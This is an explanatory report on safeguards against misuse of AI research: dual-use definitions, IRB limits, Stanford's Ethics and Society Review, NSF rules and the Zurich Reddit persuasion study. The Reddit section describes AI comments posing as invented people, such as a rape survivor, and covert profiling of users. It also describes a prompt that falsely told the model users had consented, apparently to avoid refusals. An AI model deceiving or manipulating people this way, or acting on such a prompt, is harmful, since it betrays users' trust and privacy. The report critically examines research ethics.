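# Safeguards against the misuse of AI research: ethics guidelines, oversight and risk management in practice

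## What misuse of AI research means and what can be done about it

Misuse of AI research is the use of its results, code, data or models to cause harm. Researchers publish so that other people can build on their work, but they have little control over who does. For example, a method that finds security holes in software helps both the people who patch them and the people who exploit them. Universities, funders, conferences, companies and governments have responded with codes of ethics, review panels, limits on who may obtain a model, and laws. Some of these measures can stop a project, while others only lead to a paragraph at the end of a paper.

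Dual-use research is research whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Export-control law, which governs the goods and technologies that may leave a country, uses "dual-use" more narrowly, for items with both civilian and military applications. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief on advanced AI, takes this narrower sense from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that 42 countries recognise. The Arrangement and the corresponding EU regulation both exclude software that is "generally available to the public", so a model that anyone can download may escape the controls.

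The broader sense has the opposite problem, since almost any AI method could help somebody do harm. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) proposes narrowing it by requiring a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use. Until 2026, US rules for the life sciences drew a similar line with the label "dual-use research of concern". But a test of scale could miss harms that affect people one at a time. The European Commission's *Potential misuse of research* (2021), a guidance note for grant applicants, has no such threshold. It covers surveillance technology that could curtail civil liberties and profiling methods that could help someone stigmatise or harass a minority.

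Malicious outsiders, states and customers can all misuse AI research, and they call for different safeguards. Withholding the dangerous part of the research can work against an outsider, who has no relationship with the researchers and takes what they have published. It does not stop a state or customer that has lawful access through a contract or licence. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, trace the military use of AI research to routine institutional choices, such as a university's decision to accept a defence grant, license a result or sign a partnership. Not everyone would call military use misuse. A defence ministry that pays for a targeting model presumably regards targeting as the point of the research. But if the same ministry uses the model against a persecuted minority, the harm is plain, and withholding the research from the public would not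 have prevented it.

Researchers can also cause harm themselves when a study deceives, exposes or injures the people in it. This is not strictly misuse of a result, because there may be no result yet, but this section covers it because universities designed their best-established form of review to prevent it.

AI research can be misused even when the researchers had no bad intentions. Williams-Jones (2026) argues in *When Intent Isn’t Enough* that debates about AI in bioethics focus too much on researchers' intentions and so overlook the risks that arise as research circulates and other people repurpose it.

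### One project, from grant to later use

Suppose a university group wants to train a model that predicts which chemicals are toxic. Drug developers would use it to discard dangerous candidates early, but someone else could use it to look for poisons.

The funder is the first outside body that can refuse a project. The European Commission requires applicants for EU money to consider what would happen if their project's methods and results "ended up in the wrong hands". The toxicity model would belong in the application's Security Issues Table, which covers work that could help criminals or contribute to chemical weapons. The group would then explain how it planned to reduce the risk. The Commission's suggestions include using dummy data, publishing only part of the results, and appointing an advisory board of people who do not run the project. Its reviewers can write such measures into the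 grant agreement, and a breach can reduce or end the grant. Eureka (2025), an international network for research funding, likewise makes the applicant's ethics self-assessment part of the contract. Despite these penalties, the process relies heavily on what applicants notice about their own work.

The group then downloads chemical data and trains its model on a computer, without handling chemicals or recruiting anyone. A university's institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on human participants, and this experiment has none. Many universities also have a biosafety committee, but these committees oversee work with recombinant genetic material and other hazardous biological agents, according to *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) by SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on protecting research participants. Research done wholly by computer,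 called in silico research, can go unreviewed by both. So when the group discovers what its model can do, the head of the laboratory may be the only person in a position to stop the work.

Editors and peer reviewers can ask for cuts or reject the paper. This kind of check has the longest history in the life sciences. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) reports that the field has no international standard for weighing risks and benefits, and that many journals make some assessment voluntarily but not consistently. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, a summary of a meeting with publishers in September 2025, lists author declarations, expert review and procedures for escalating hard cases. It also names alternative publication routes as a vulnerability. If a journal rejects the toxicity paper, the group can try a less demanding journal or post the manuscript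 as a preprint.

The group decides separately how to release the model, together with its university and any site that hosts the files. It could keep the model private, offer it through a website and log the queries, or give it only to vetted users (gated access). It could also publish the trained parameters, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. Once copies have spread, nobody can recall them. A licence can forbid particular uses, which may restrain a company worried about lawsuits and its reputation but will hardly deter someone who intends to poison people.

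The remaining safeguard is control over use. If the group runs the model on its own servers, it can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Large AI companies have written policies for this, called safety frameworks, that set out which safeguards a model's dangerous capabilities require. For an open-weight model, the remaining barriers are outside the software and include the police, the courts and the firms that sell chemicals. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends several layers of safeguards, including order screening by suppliers of materials and synthesis services. It also gives reasons not to rely on any single layer: people get around access controls, automatic classifiers make mistakes, and human review can become perfunctory.

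Control weakens along this path, which is a reason to act early. Brenneis (2025) argues in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* that because AI is hard to govern, protective measures have to start early in the research process. But people know least at the beginning. When the funder reads the toxicity proposal, nobody can tell whether the model will be accurate enough to be useful for either legitimate work or misuse.

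### What an institutional review board can stop

Universities already have institutional review boards (IRBs), which seem a natural choice for reviewing AI research for misuse. In the United States, these boards have far more power than journal reviewers. Their powers come from the Common Rule, a federal regulation on research with human participants. According to the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the US Department of Health and Human Services, a board has at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution, and can approve a study, require changes or disapprove it. Federal agencies may support research covered by the rule only at institutions that have promised in writing to comply. If a study needs the board's approval, work cannot begin until the institution has certified that approval.

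Most AI misuse never comes under that power, for several reasons. The first is that the rule applies only to research on a "human subject", a living individual whom the investigator interacts with or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses. A molecule is not a human subject, so the toxicity project falls outside the rule, as does a lot of AI research. In the checklist attached to *AgentFugue* (2026), a paper about teams of AI agents, the entry for IRB approval is correctly marked "NA" because the work involved no human-subjects research.

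A project that uses data about people may not need ethics review either. The Common Rule exempts the secondary use of identifiable information that is publicly available, such as photographs from public websites used to train a face-recognition system, and of information recorded so that nobody can readily identify the individuals. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) concludes that these exemptions cover much AI research, and calls much of the resulting work "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective". It points out that the exemptions were not written with AI in mind, and that combining datasets can now identify people whom no single dataset reveals.

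When a project does come before the board, under section 46.111(a)(2) of the HHS regulation the board should leave "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained", such as effects on public policy, out of the risks it considers. The same paragraph lets the board count the importance of the expected knowledge in the study's favour. SACHRP objected that this lets boards consider benefits to society at large but not harms to it. It expected most boards to read the clause as ruling out protection against group harms such as profiling.

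The committee tried to define which effects count as long-range in its paper on non-subjects, people whom research puts at risk without their taking part in it. SACHRP advised boards to consider direct and immediate harm to such people, and to leave aside harm that depends on a chain of later events. In its example, a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders, the board should consider that the study might stigmatise the families, but not that the findings might lead a government to put such families under surveillance. SACHRP (2022) describes its documents as advisory, so they are not official policy. By the committee's reasoning, the toxicity model would pass even if a board did see it, however grave the possible outcome, because a stranger would have to obtain the model, pick a compound, make it and use it.

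The rule that keeps institutional review boards (IRBs) from considering the long-range effects of research is defensible. A board that could refuse a study because of what somebody might one day do with the findings could refuse nearly any study, including research whose political implications its members dislike. Researchers already complain of "mission creep" by IRBs. But the rule doesn't make anyone else responsible for considering long-range effects.

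Some people would widen the boards' job anyway. *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review* makes a case for requiring IRB oversight of big-data research even when a project recruits no participants and uses no identifiable data, and for continuing that oversight through to the publication of results. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* makes the more modest proposal that, before development starts, the team state what its system is for, whom it serves, where it will run and which decisions its outputs may not settle. That would help a board notice when a hospital tool is being used in ways nobody had examined, but it would not bind someone outside the project who downloads the tool.

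Boards may also lack the expertise to understand the data, methods or risks of security research, according to *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), which notes that peer reviewers have caught ethical problems that boards had not flagged. *EthicAlly* (2025) recounts an old complaint from social scientists that compulsory review reduces ethical thinking to a "tick box exercise". Sending every machine-learning project to an IRB would probably have the same effect.

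### Four questions to ask of any safeguard

The IRB has plenty of power and little reach, at least where misuse is concerned. Other safeguards reach widely and have no power. To see which is which, it helps to ask the following:

- What work does it cover? The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or regulates, so an AI company spending its own money may be outside it altogether.
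- What triggers it? Often this is the researcher's own declaration, which fails when the researcher has not noticed the danger or would rather not mention it.
- Can the reviewer stop the work, or only comment on it?
- What happens to people who ignore it? Losing a grant is a serious matter for a laboratory that lives on grants.

Sahoo and colleagues place the most emphasis on the power to stop research. They argue that ethics statements and impact assessments can make things worse, because people at an institution may feel they have dealt with their concerns once they have documented them. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a survey of papers on AI agents for hacking, found that 57% recognised dual use and 15% reported countermeasures, which is some evidence of a gap between noticing risks and acting on them.

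As a remedy, they propose a veto, a protected right to block the transfer or deployment of research when a credible risk appears. They support it with a small mathematical model in which responsibility is spread over *n* actors, each of whom coordinates with the rest with probability α. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is α^(*n*−1)/*n*. With their default values of six actors and α = 0.95, the share is about 13%. Adding a veto raises it to 100%, but only because the model defines it that way, so the calculation illustrates their claim and gives no evidence for it. They acknowledge that hostile actors could capture a veto body, and they call for studies of real veto decisions.

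### The costs of weak rules and of strong ones

People who want stronger rules think only binding ones are worth having, because they worry about competition as well as carelessness. A university that turns down a defence contract loses the money, and a less scrupulous one may take it, so voluntary restraint puts the university that practises it at a disadvantage. They also see more at stake when a model's weights are released openly, because a mistake then can't be undone.

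But rules strong enough to stop misuse could also stop a lot of good work. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that broad suppression of dual-use capabilities could impede medicine, public health and defensive research. Hospital toxicologists and agencies preparing for a chemical attack, for example, want the same detailed predictions from the toxicity model as a poisoner would. Other scientists need the model and its data to check the results, a conflict between reproducibility and security that also came up at WHO's meeting with publishers. The harm done by restrictions is hard to measure because, unlike the victims of a poisoning, the patients who would have lived if a laboratory had been allowed to share its model can't be identified.

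The two worries conflict less when a rule targets a particular step. Sahoo and colleagues would allow a veto over transfer and deployment but not over inquiry or publication, which answers much of the objection for a contract with a defence firm. This helps less with the toxicity model, because if the group publishes the parameters along with the paper, it also transfers the model.

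## Review before funding at Stanford

Stanford University has attached a second review to grant funding to try to cover the risks that institutional review boards (IRBs) leave out. Since 2020, a faculty panel called the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) has assessed the harm that AI projects could do outside the laboratory. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research across the university, does not release a grant until the researchers have completed the review.

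The idea for the review came out of a failed grant application. In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, an interview with four of the founders, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls an email from the philosopher Debra Satz, who remarked that IRBs deal with risks to human subjects and not to human society. Bernstein reasoned that AI researchers can often avoid an IRB but still have to apply for funding. He and the political scientist Margaret Levi pitched the idea to the leaders of HAI, who put them in touch with the bioethicist David Magnus.

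### From the statement to the money

Applicants submit a statement of about one page with their proposal. The instructions, Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, suggest that applicants describe each risk, give a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and commit to a specific measure in their own research design. One example is a sensing algorithm that an authoritarian government or an employer might take over for surveillance. The principle is that the people being sensed should have control, and the commitment is to run the algorithm and keep all the data on the user's own device.

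Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers added the part about commitments (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*).

HAI first judges the proposals on their merits and sends the panel only those it would like to fund. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one from a different discipline. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The chairs use the scores, which the researchers never see, to pick the hardest cases for a panel meeting. After the meeting, the panel clears some projects and asks the rest for a reply. The first comments are anonymous so that a critical panellist doesn't fall out with a colleague, and the chairs handle all later correspondence.

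This exchange takes one to two weeks, according to the panel's website, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The researchers' replies and any new commitments become addenda to the original statement. The panel then sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money.

The panel can recommend against a grant, but HAI makes the final decision. HAI's leadership also settles cases where the researchers and the panel cannot agree. According to the instructions, the panel's goal is to act "as a coach, not a reviewer", but Bernstein and colleagues admit that the professors on it tend to act like reviewers.

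### The first year and the record since

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its comments, and three of the seed projects went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals.

In 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panellists raised an ethical issue that the researchers' statement had not mentioned. Ten research teams had brought up dual use, and panellists raised it as a new issue in eight more projects. But the panel offered specific ways to reduce a risk in only six cases. Some researchers complained in interviews about this lack of practical advice. One medical researcher said the panel had not helped the team decide whether the benefits of its work outweighed the harms.

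Bernstein and colleagues describe two projects that could obviously be misused, and in both cases the panel accepted rather little from the researchers. The first team wanted to build remote-sensing models for sustainability research. It acknowledged that intelligence agencies in authoritarian states could use such models for mass surveillance, but argued that those states already had the data to build their own, and it promised to work only on sustainability. The panellists objected that naming a possible misuse "does not carry teeth", but they approved the project without asking for a reply.

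The second team was developing a noninvasive way to sense stress at work, which a repressive government or an oppressive employer might want. Here the panel did ask for specific design features. The team explained how it would protect its data, and promised that every paper from the project would describe the design's privacy protections and why they mattered. That might influence other researchers, but it would not stop an employer from building a version without those protections.

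The organisers evaluated the first year by surveying the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects, and received answers from 23 projects. People from outside the panel and the funding programme then interviewed 16 researchers from 15 projects. Every survey respondent was willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project, though with so few respondents the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. The interviews suggest a smaller effect. Four interviewees could name a specific part of their research that they had changed, and two of them described the change as significant. One engineering team was thinking of making privacy its leading research question. Another researcher said the panel's comments were about data collection, which the project had already finished.

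The review probably changed some projects, but a survey of researchers can't show whether it prevented any misuse. Bernstein and colleagues point out that they did not know respondents' views on ethics before the review, and that a few had applied to HAI because of it. The survey also had no comparison group of unreviewed projects, and all the respondents led projects that HAI wanted to fund. Even in a better survey, researchers could report what they changed but not what someone outside the team would have done with the original version. Finding out would require following reviewed and unreviewed projects for years, and misuse would have to be common and visible enough to count. In the survey, 73% agreed that the review had made public criticism of their project less likely, but this benefits the researchers and isn't evidence that the review prevented misuse.

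In a letter to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the review's organisers reported that by November 2024 the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, worth over $67 million in grants (Stanford HAI, 2024). The organisers code every proposal, together with the panel's comments, for the risks that come up. Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, "motivated misuse" in 61% and worsening inequities in 60%. The 61% refers to projects where somebody raised the possibility of misuse, and nobody has reported how many of those projects were later misused.

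In the first year, the equivalent figure was about half, counting both the eight seed projects where the panel raised dual use and the ten where the researchers did. Part of the rise may be due to the instructions, which now list dual use among the common risks.

The review is still a condition of HAI funding. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* (2025) offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each and required an ethics statement with every proposal.

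### The toxicity project and the misuse framework

One project in the 2024 letter is a real version of the toxicity model described earlier. The researchers proposed an algorithm to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. While working through the examples in the statement's instructions, they realised that someone could use it to identify and develop poisons. They promised to tell users what the tool was for and to set up some way of monitoring its use.

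The panel thought this was too little for a tool that would attract malicious users, and encouraged the researchers to do more. But they did not know what else to do. They consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. They then returned to the panel for help, although nobody had required them to.

In Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025), Magnus says that other researchers going through the review also kept asking how to limit misuse of their technology "but had no idea of what to do". Other chemists had made the danger hard to ignore in 2022 by showing that a drug-discovery model could be used to design toxic molecules. Stanford's organisers formed a group, including biologists, lawyers and security scholars, that published its answer in November 2024.

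*Toward a framework for risk mitigation of potential misuse of artificial intelligence* (Trotsyuk, Waeiss and colleagues, 2024) sets out that answer as the following sequence of steps for researchers in biomedical AI. The toxicity examples are illustrations added here.

1. Look for existing ethical frameworks and regulations that could be adapted to the project. The toxicity team might start with the rules on chemical weapons.
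2. Try off-the-shelf AI solutions, such as a ready-made filter that flags suspicious queries.
3. Build safeguards into the design of the model itself, for example by leaving nerve agents out of the training data.
4. If the potential for harmful misuse remains and the risks outweigh the benefits, consider another way of answering the research question. A model that predicts only liver damage might be enough for some drug developers.
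5. If the risks are still too great, consider a new research question.

Trotsyuk and colleagues apply these steps to drug and chemical discovery, synthetic data, and "ambient intelligence" (passive monitoring of patients by AI). In its account, Stanford HAI adds specific measures, such as restricted access and audits of the underlying data, and says researchers should keep reassessing the risks as they work.

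The framework is useful mainly because it gives a team something to try once the team has admitted that its work is dangerous. It also addresses the possibility that no safeguard will be good enough, which an ethics statement can easily avoid. The last two steps are difficult because they could end the project, and the researchers themselves decide when they have reached them. Researchers are unlikely to be neutral about whether their own work is worth the risk.

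The review deserves credit for producing the framework. But the letter does not report what the team finally built, who can use it or whether anyone monitors the queries, so the review's best-known success is limited to written guidance.

### How much a grant can enforce

The panel's only leverage is funding. Bernstein and colleagues respond to the concern that the review threatens academic freedom by saying that researchers "are still free to pursue their research through other funding sources". This is a fair defence, but it also describes the easiest way to avoid the review. A project funded by a company or a private donor never reaches the panel, and a well-funded laboratory can do without $75,000. The prospect of an ethics review may also have attracted some researchers to HAI and deterred others from applying.

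In the first-year survey, 20 of the 26 researchers who responded agreed at least somewhat that the panel should be able to reject proposals. At least one panellist had wanted to veto several projects. Views in the interviews were more mixed, and engineers were the most hesitant. One feared that reviewers would end up scoring proposals on scientific merit plus social good, and another thought ethically troubling outcomes made a subject more important to study. A medical researcher made what may be the best argument against a veto, which is that it is unclear how much authority the panel should have when, unlike an IRB, it would face no serious consequences for approving harmful experiments.

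The panel's opinion carries some weight in practice, since HAI's 2025 call lists its recommendation as one of seven selection criteria. According to the 2024 letter, when no feasible safeguard is sufficient, the panel tells the funder that the benefits do not outweigh the risks. The letter gives no example of a project that lost its grant this way. This could be because coaching works well enough to make refusal unnecessary or because the panel is reluctant to refuse anyone, but the public record doesn't show which.

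Follow-up after funding is a bigger weakness, and probably an easier one to fix. Bernstein and colleagues planned to have researchers report each year on whether their project had changed enough to need another review. The 2025 call requires a final report one year after the funds arrive, covering findings, impact, future plans and a list of publications and other outputs. The listed contents don't include whether the team kept the commitments in its ethics statement. HAI may check this in some other way, but the published terms don't mention it. Seed grants last only a year, so a report at the end would come after the money was spent. Holding back part of the grant until the team had shown its safeguards would give the panel some leverage over what researchers do as well as what they promise.

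The panel also depends on professors' time. Magnus said in the founders' interview that reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is quite different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues suggest staff could screen proposals first, which they think would cut the number faculty read by about half.

Another option is to review fewer projects more thoroughly. In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) propose a review before anyone builds a biological AI model, with funding as a natural point of control. The review would apply only if developers could reasonably expect the model to have a dangerous capability or planned to train it on sensitive pathogen data, which they expect to cover a small fraction of models. To the objection that nobody can foresee misuse so early, they respond that many biological models have a specific purpose from the start.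 EVEScape, for example, was built to predict viral mutations that evade the immune system. The objection is much stronger for general-purpose language models, because they can develop dangerous abilities that nobody intended.

### Other universities and the National Science Foundation

Stanford's organisers put their materials online because they wanted other institutions to copy them. Levi said in 2021 that they were eager to work with other universities and firms. Neither that interview nor the 2024 letter names another university that has adopted the review. The EU reviewed ethics at the funding stage before Stanford did. Under Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics review, usually after the scientific evaluation (*Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*).

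A rule from a large public funder could spread the practice much faster than persuasion, and the US Congress has required one. Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, now in the U.S. Code, gave the NSF's director 24 months to revise the instructions for grant proposals so that applicants address ethical and societal considerations "where such considerations are applicable". The director must evaluate what they write. In *Making the Most of the “Ethical and Societal Considerations”* (2023), David Guston, a former director of a centre on nanotechnology in society, called this a historic turn because Congress had never before asked the NSF to address such considerations across its entire portfolio. The NSF already had a "broader impacts" criterion, but critics said it treated every impact as positive.

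The law is loosely worded. Applicants may describe foreseeable risks, including products that could deliberately or accidentally cause significant harm, or they may state that no such risks are apparent. Ethics counts in award decisions only "as deemed necessary by the Director". After the award, the director need only encourage researchers to update their assessment in annual reports. A funder could comply with a checkbox, but it could also set up a review close to Stanford's under the same text.

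The deadline was 9 August 2024. On 27 August, the National Science Foundation published its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024), which asked the public how to carry out the section. Responses were first due in November, but the foundation later extended the date to 13 December. The request did not commit the foundation to act on the answers.

The answers differed. Stanford's group wanted the NSF to ask about potential harm alongside broader impacts, and to add one or two reviewers with the right expertise to existing panels. FASEB (2024), a federation of biological and biomedical research societies, objected to using merit review for ethics and preferred that agency staff check only the proposals they were already inclined to fund. Stanford's own review also comes after the merit decision, so the timing FASEB proposed is closer to Stanford's practice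 than to what the Stanford group recommended.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) has since carried out other parts of the same Act. A supplement to its 2024 proposal guide, which the NSF kept in force after deferring a new edition, bars funding for universities that have agreements with Confucius Institutes, unless the director grants a waiver. In June 2026 the agency proposed to replace the guide. One stated aim of the draft is to include changes that statutes require (National Science Foundation, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) lists the changes most relevant to researchers, including new rules on research security, open access and the termination of grants. The list does not include an ethics statement under Section 10343, but it is selective and the full draft may contain one. Comments closed on 24 August 2026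 (Neely, *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance*, 2026), two years after the date by which Congress had wanted the new instructions in place.

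## The University of Zurich's AI persuasion experiment on Reddit

The ethics committee that reviewed an AI persuasion study at the University of Zurich in 2024 could only give advice, whereas Stanford's panel can ask a funder to hold back a grant. The Zurich researchers went ahead without following most of the advice. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debate forum with almost four million members, without telling anyone there.

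People on the forum post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to any commenter whose reply makes them reconsider. The team wanted to measure how persuasive large language models are in this kind of ordinary debate. In their unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers point out that many earlier experiments used paid participants who knew they were being observed, so it was unclear whether the results would hold elsewhere. They left their names off the draft, and the university declined to identify them.

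### How the experiment worked

The team's software picked out new posts that a model could answer without knowing about recent events, and randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalization:** the models also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
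- **Community Aligned:** the reply came from a model with extra training on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a model acting as judge chose one through a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the winning reply after a random delay of at least ten minutes. According to the draft, a researcher reviewed every comment to make sure nothing harmful or unethical was posted.

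The Decoder reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. Many of the comments relied on invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* includes the examples of a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Another account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, which suggests that the researchers did not review the comments very strictly.

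Nobody on the forum had consented, but the team told its profiling model that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". In the same prompt, reproduced in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the team told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. The team presumably wrote this to keep the model from refusing, which would mean they were also getting around an AI company's safeguards.

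### What the draft found

Personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time (95% confidence interval 13% to 25%), generic replies 17% (12% to 23%), and replies from the community-aligned model 9% (5% to 14%). Human commenters earned one about 3% of the time. The researchers ranked the personalized replies in the 99th percentile when compared with individual users.

These numbers have limitations. The team commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that were later deleted, which left 478. If people who disliked the AI's reply were more likely to delete their post, the remaining sample would overstate how persuasive the AI was. The researchers checked whether reply speed, topic or readability could explain the result, but they report no such check for deletions. A delta is also a weak measure of persuasion, because nobody asked the posters later whether they still held the new view.

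The invented identities are a more serious problem because a person who made up a suitable life story for every thread might also do much better than 3%. The experiment therefore can't separate skill at argument from willingness to lie. The gap is large enough that the AI probably did persuade more people than a typical commenter, but its size is weak evidence of how persuasive honest AI arguments would be.

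Profiling users, perhaps the most intrusive part of the study, made no clear difference. The personalized and generic results are one percentage point apart, and their intervals overlap almost completely.

### The committee's advice and what the team did

In April 2024, a researcher then employed at the university submitted four studies, of which only this one used AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences called the AI study "exceptionally challenging". In a statement to 404 Media, the university said the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

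The researchers broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments, which they admitted and apologised for. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, a moderator said the bots had also violated Reddit's own ban on misleading impersonation.

The advice to inform participants "as much as possible" left more room for interpretation. The researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible", so perhaps they thought it wasn't possible to inform participants at all. They contacted the moderators only after collecting the data, and users found out from a post by the moderators in late April 2025.

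The researchers justified the study to the forum by saying that the topic was important enough to make it "crucial", even if it broke the rules. The university's statement does not mention whether the committee received a fuller justification before the experiment began.

### Why the advice had no legal force

Switzerland's Human Research Act covers research on diseases and on the structure and functioning of the human body. A cantonal commission must approve such research before it starts. A persuasion experiment on a web forum falls outside the Act, so the law requires no ethics review.

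The University of Zurich's *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018) largely lets the people running these other projects decide whether to seek ethical review. A project manager may ask for a review because a funder or publisher wants one, or as a precaution. The policy recognises that experiments can harm people who are deceived or don't know they are taking part, but it does not make review compulsory even for such experiments.

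The committee's rules of procedure, *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), are consistent with this advisory role. The committee acts only when a project leader applies, and it gives a positive, negative or conditionally positive opinion. The rules do not give it the power to halt a study or punish anyone. A US institutional review board, by contrast, can disapprove a study that needs its approval, and China has made ethics committees compulsory for some AI work.

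The moderators also complained that the team had switched to personalized arguments without a new ethics review. Under the same rules, a project leader should apply again if a change means that a "no" answer on the faculty's ethics checklist is no longer clearly correct. But the answer on covert participation would have been "yes" from the start, and the checklist had no question about profiling people from their public posts, so the switch might not have called for a new application.

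Responsibility is even less clear because the university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment. It said no Zurich researchers or students were working on the project at that point. If so, the university would have struggled to enforce even a binding decision.

Yet the draft states that the study "was approved by the University of Zurich's Ethics Committee". The university has described the committee's advice but not its formal opinion, so any explanation of this statement is partly a guess. The committee seems most likely to have given a conditionally positive opinion, which a researcher could easily report as approval without the conditions.

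The university's own wording makes it easier to confuse an ethics committee's opinion with permission. Its 2018 policy uses the phrase "review and approval" for what funders and publishers want from the voluntary process. The Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2022) does not name Zurich, but it closely matches the university's current form and is probably an earlier version. It required researchers who answered "yes" to a risk question to apply for "Genehmigung" (approval). Someone who reads "approved" in a paper can't tell whether a committee gave permission or an opinion with serious reservations.

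### Consequences for the researchers

The moderators complained to the university before they told the forum. The faculty's ethics commission replied that it had issued the principal investigator a formal warning. But the university considered the risks minimal and the findings important, and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate and outside the commission's powers.

Within days of the moderators' post, Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned the accounts. After the public anger and the legal threat, the researchers apologised again, more fully, and decided not to publish the paper, although the ethics process would have allowed them to.

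Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the profiling. She had not opened a formal investigation and first had to work out whether the university or individual researchers were responsible.

### Changes to the university's rules

The university also promised that the committee would adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before experiments. The faculty's form for spring 2026, the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), reflects part of this promise. It has a new question about whether a study might conflict with the norms of the participants' community or platform. According to its notes, which mention online platforms with their own rules, researchers often need to work with community representatives.

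In other ways the form is less strict than before. A "yes" now makes an application to the committee "recommended", whereas the 2022 version required one. Under the notes, researchers may also sometimes depart from local rules if they weigh and justify doing so. In 2024 the committee had told the Reddit team to comply fully.

The faculty's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), its guidance for ethics applications, is stricter about deception. Researchers must explain the deception to participants immediately after collecting the data, and must get written consent afterwards to use data they collected covertly. The Reddit team would have had to ask hundreds of strangers for this consent. But the guidance does not mention AI or online platforms, and the university's page on *Research involving Human Beings* still says that the law requires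 no ethics review for research outside the scope of the Human Research Act.

The new question would not have caught anything in this case, because the committee had already noticed the problem with Reddit's rules and told the researchers about it. The committee may still have become stricter in ways its forms don't show.

### Was the deception justified?

The researchers had a reasonable argument for a field experiment. People who want to manipulate an election will not announce their bots, so platforms need to know how well covert AI persuasion works and whether anybody notices it. According to the draft, no user voiced suspicion that AI had written the comments. Labeling the comments as AI-written would have ruined the test. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, misinformation researchers cited by Swissinfo, accept that some studies in their field are impossible without deception.

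But Murphy and Greene also think researchers should tell people from the start that they are in a study, and get explicit consent to use their data. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst similarly argues that participants have a right to know about the risks even when these are low.

Other critics disputed that the risks were low. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab worried that people would stop trusting that they were debating humans, which would harm the whole forum. The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who asked first, and pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's data.

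OpenAI's method can't show whether a live community would spot the bots, so it is not a full substitute. But the team had options between labeling every comment and complete secrecy. For example, they could have asked the moderators to announce that a study would take place sometime in the next year and let members opt out. This might have made people a little more suspicious, but it would have kept most of the realism. The need for secrecy also doesn't justify having a bot pose as a rape survivor, because the team could have hidden that the bots were AI without inventing a trauma.

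### Grading research on deceptive AI by risk

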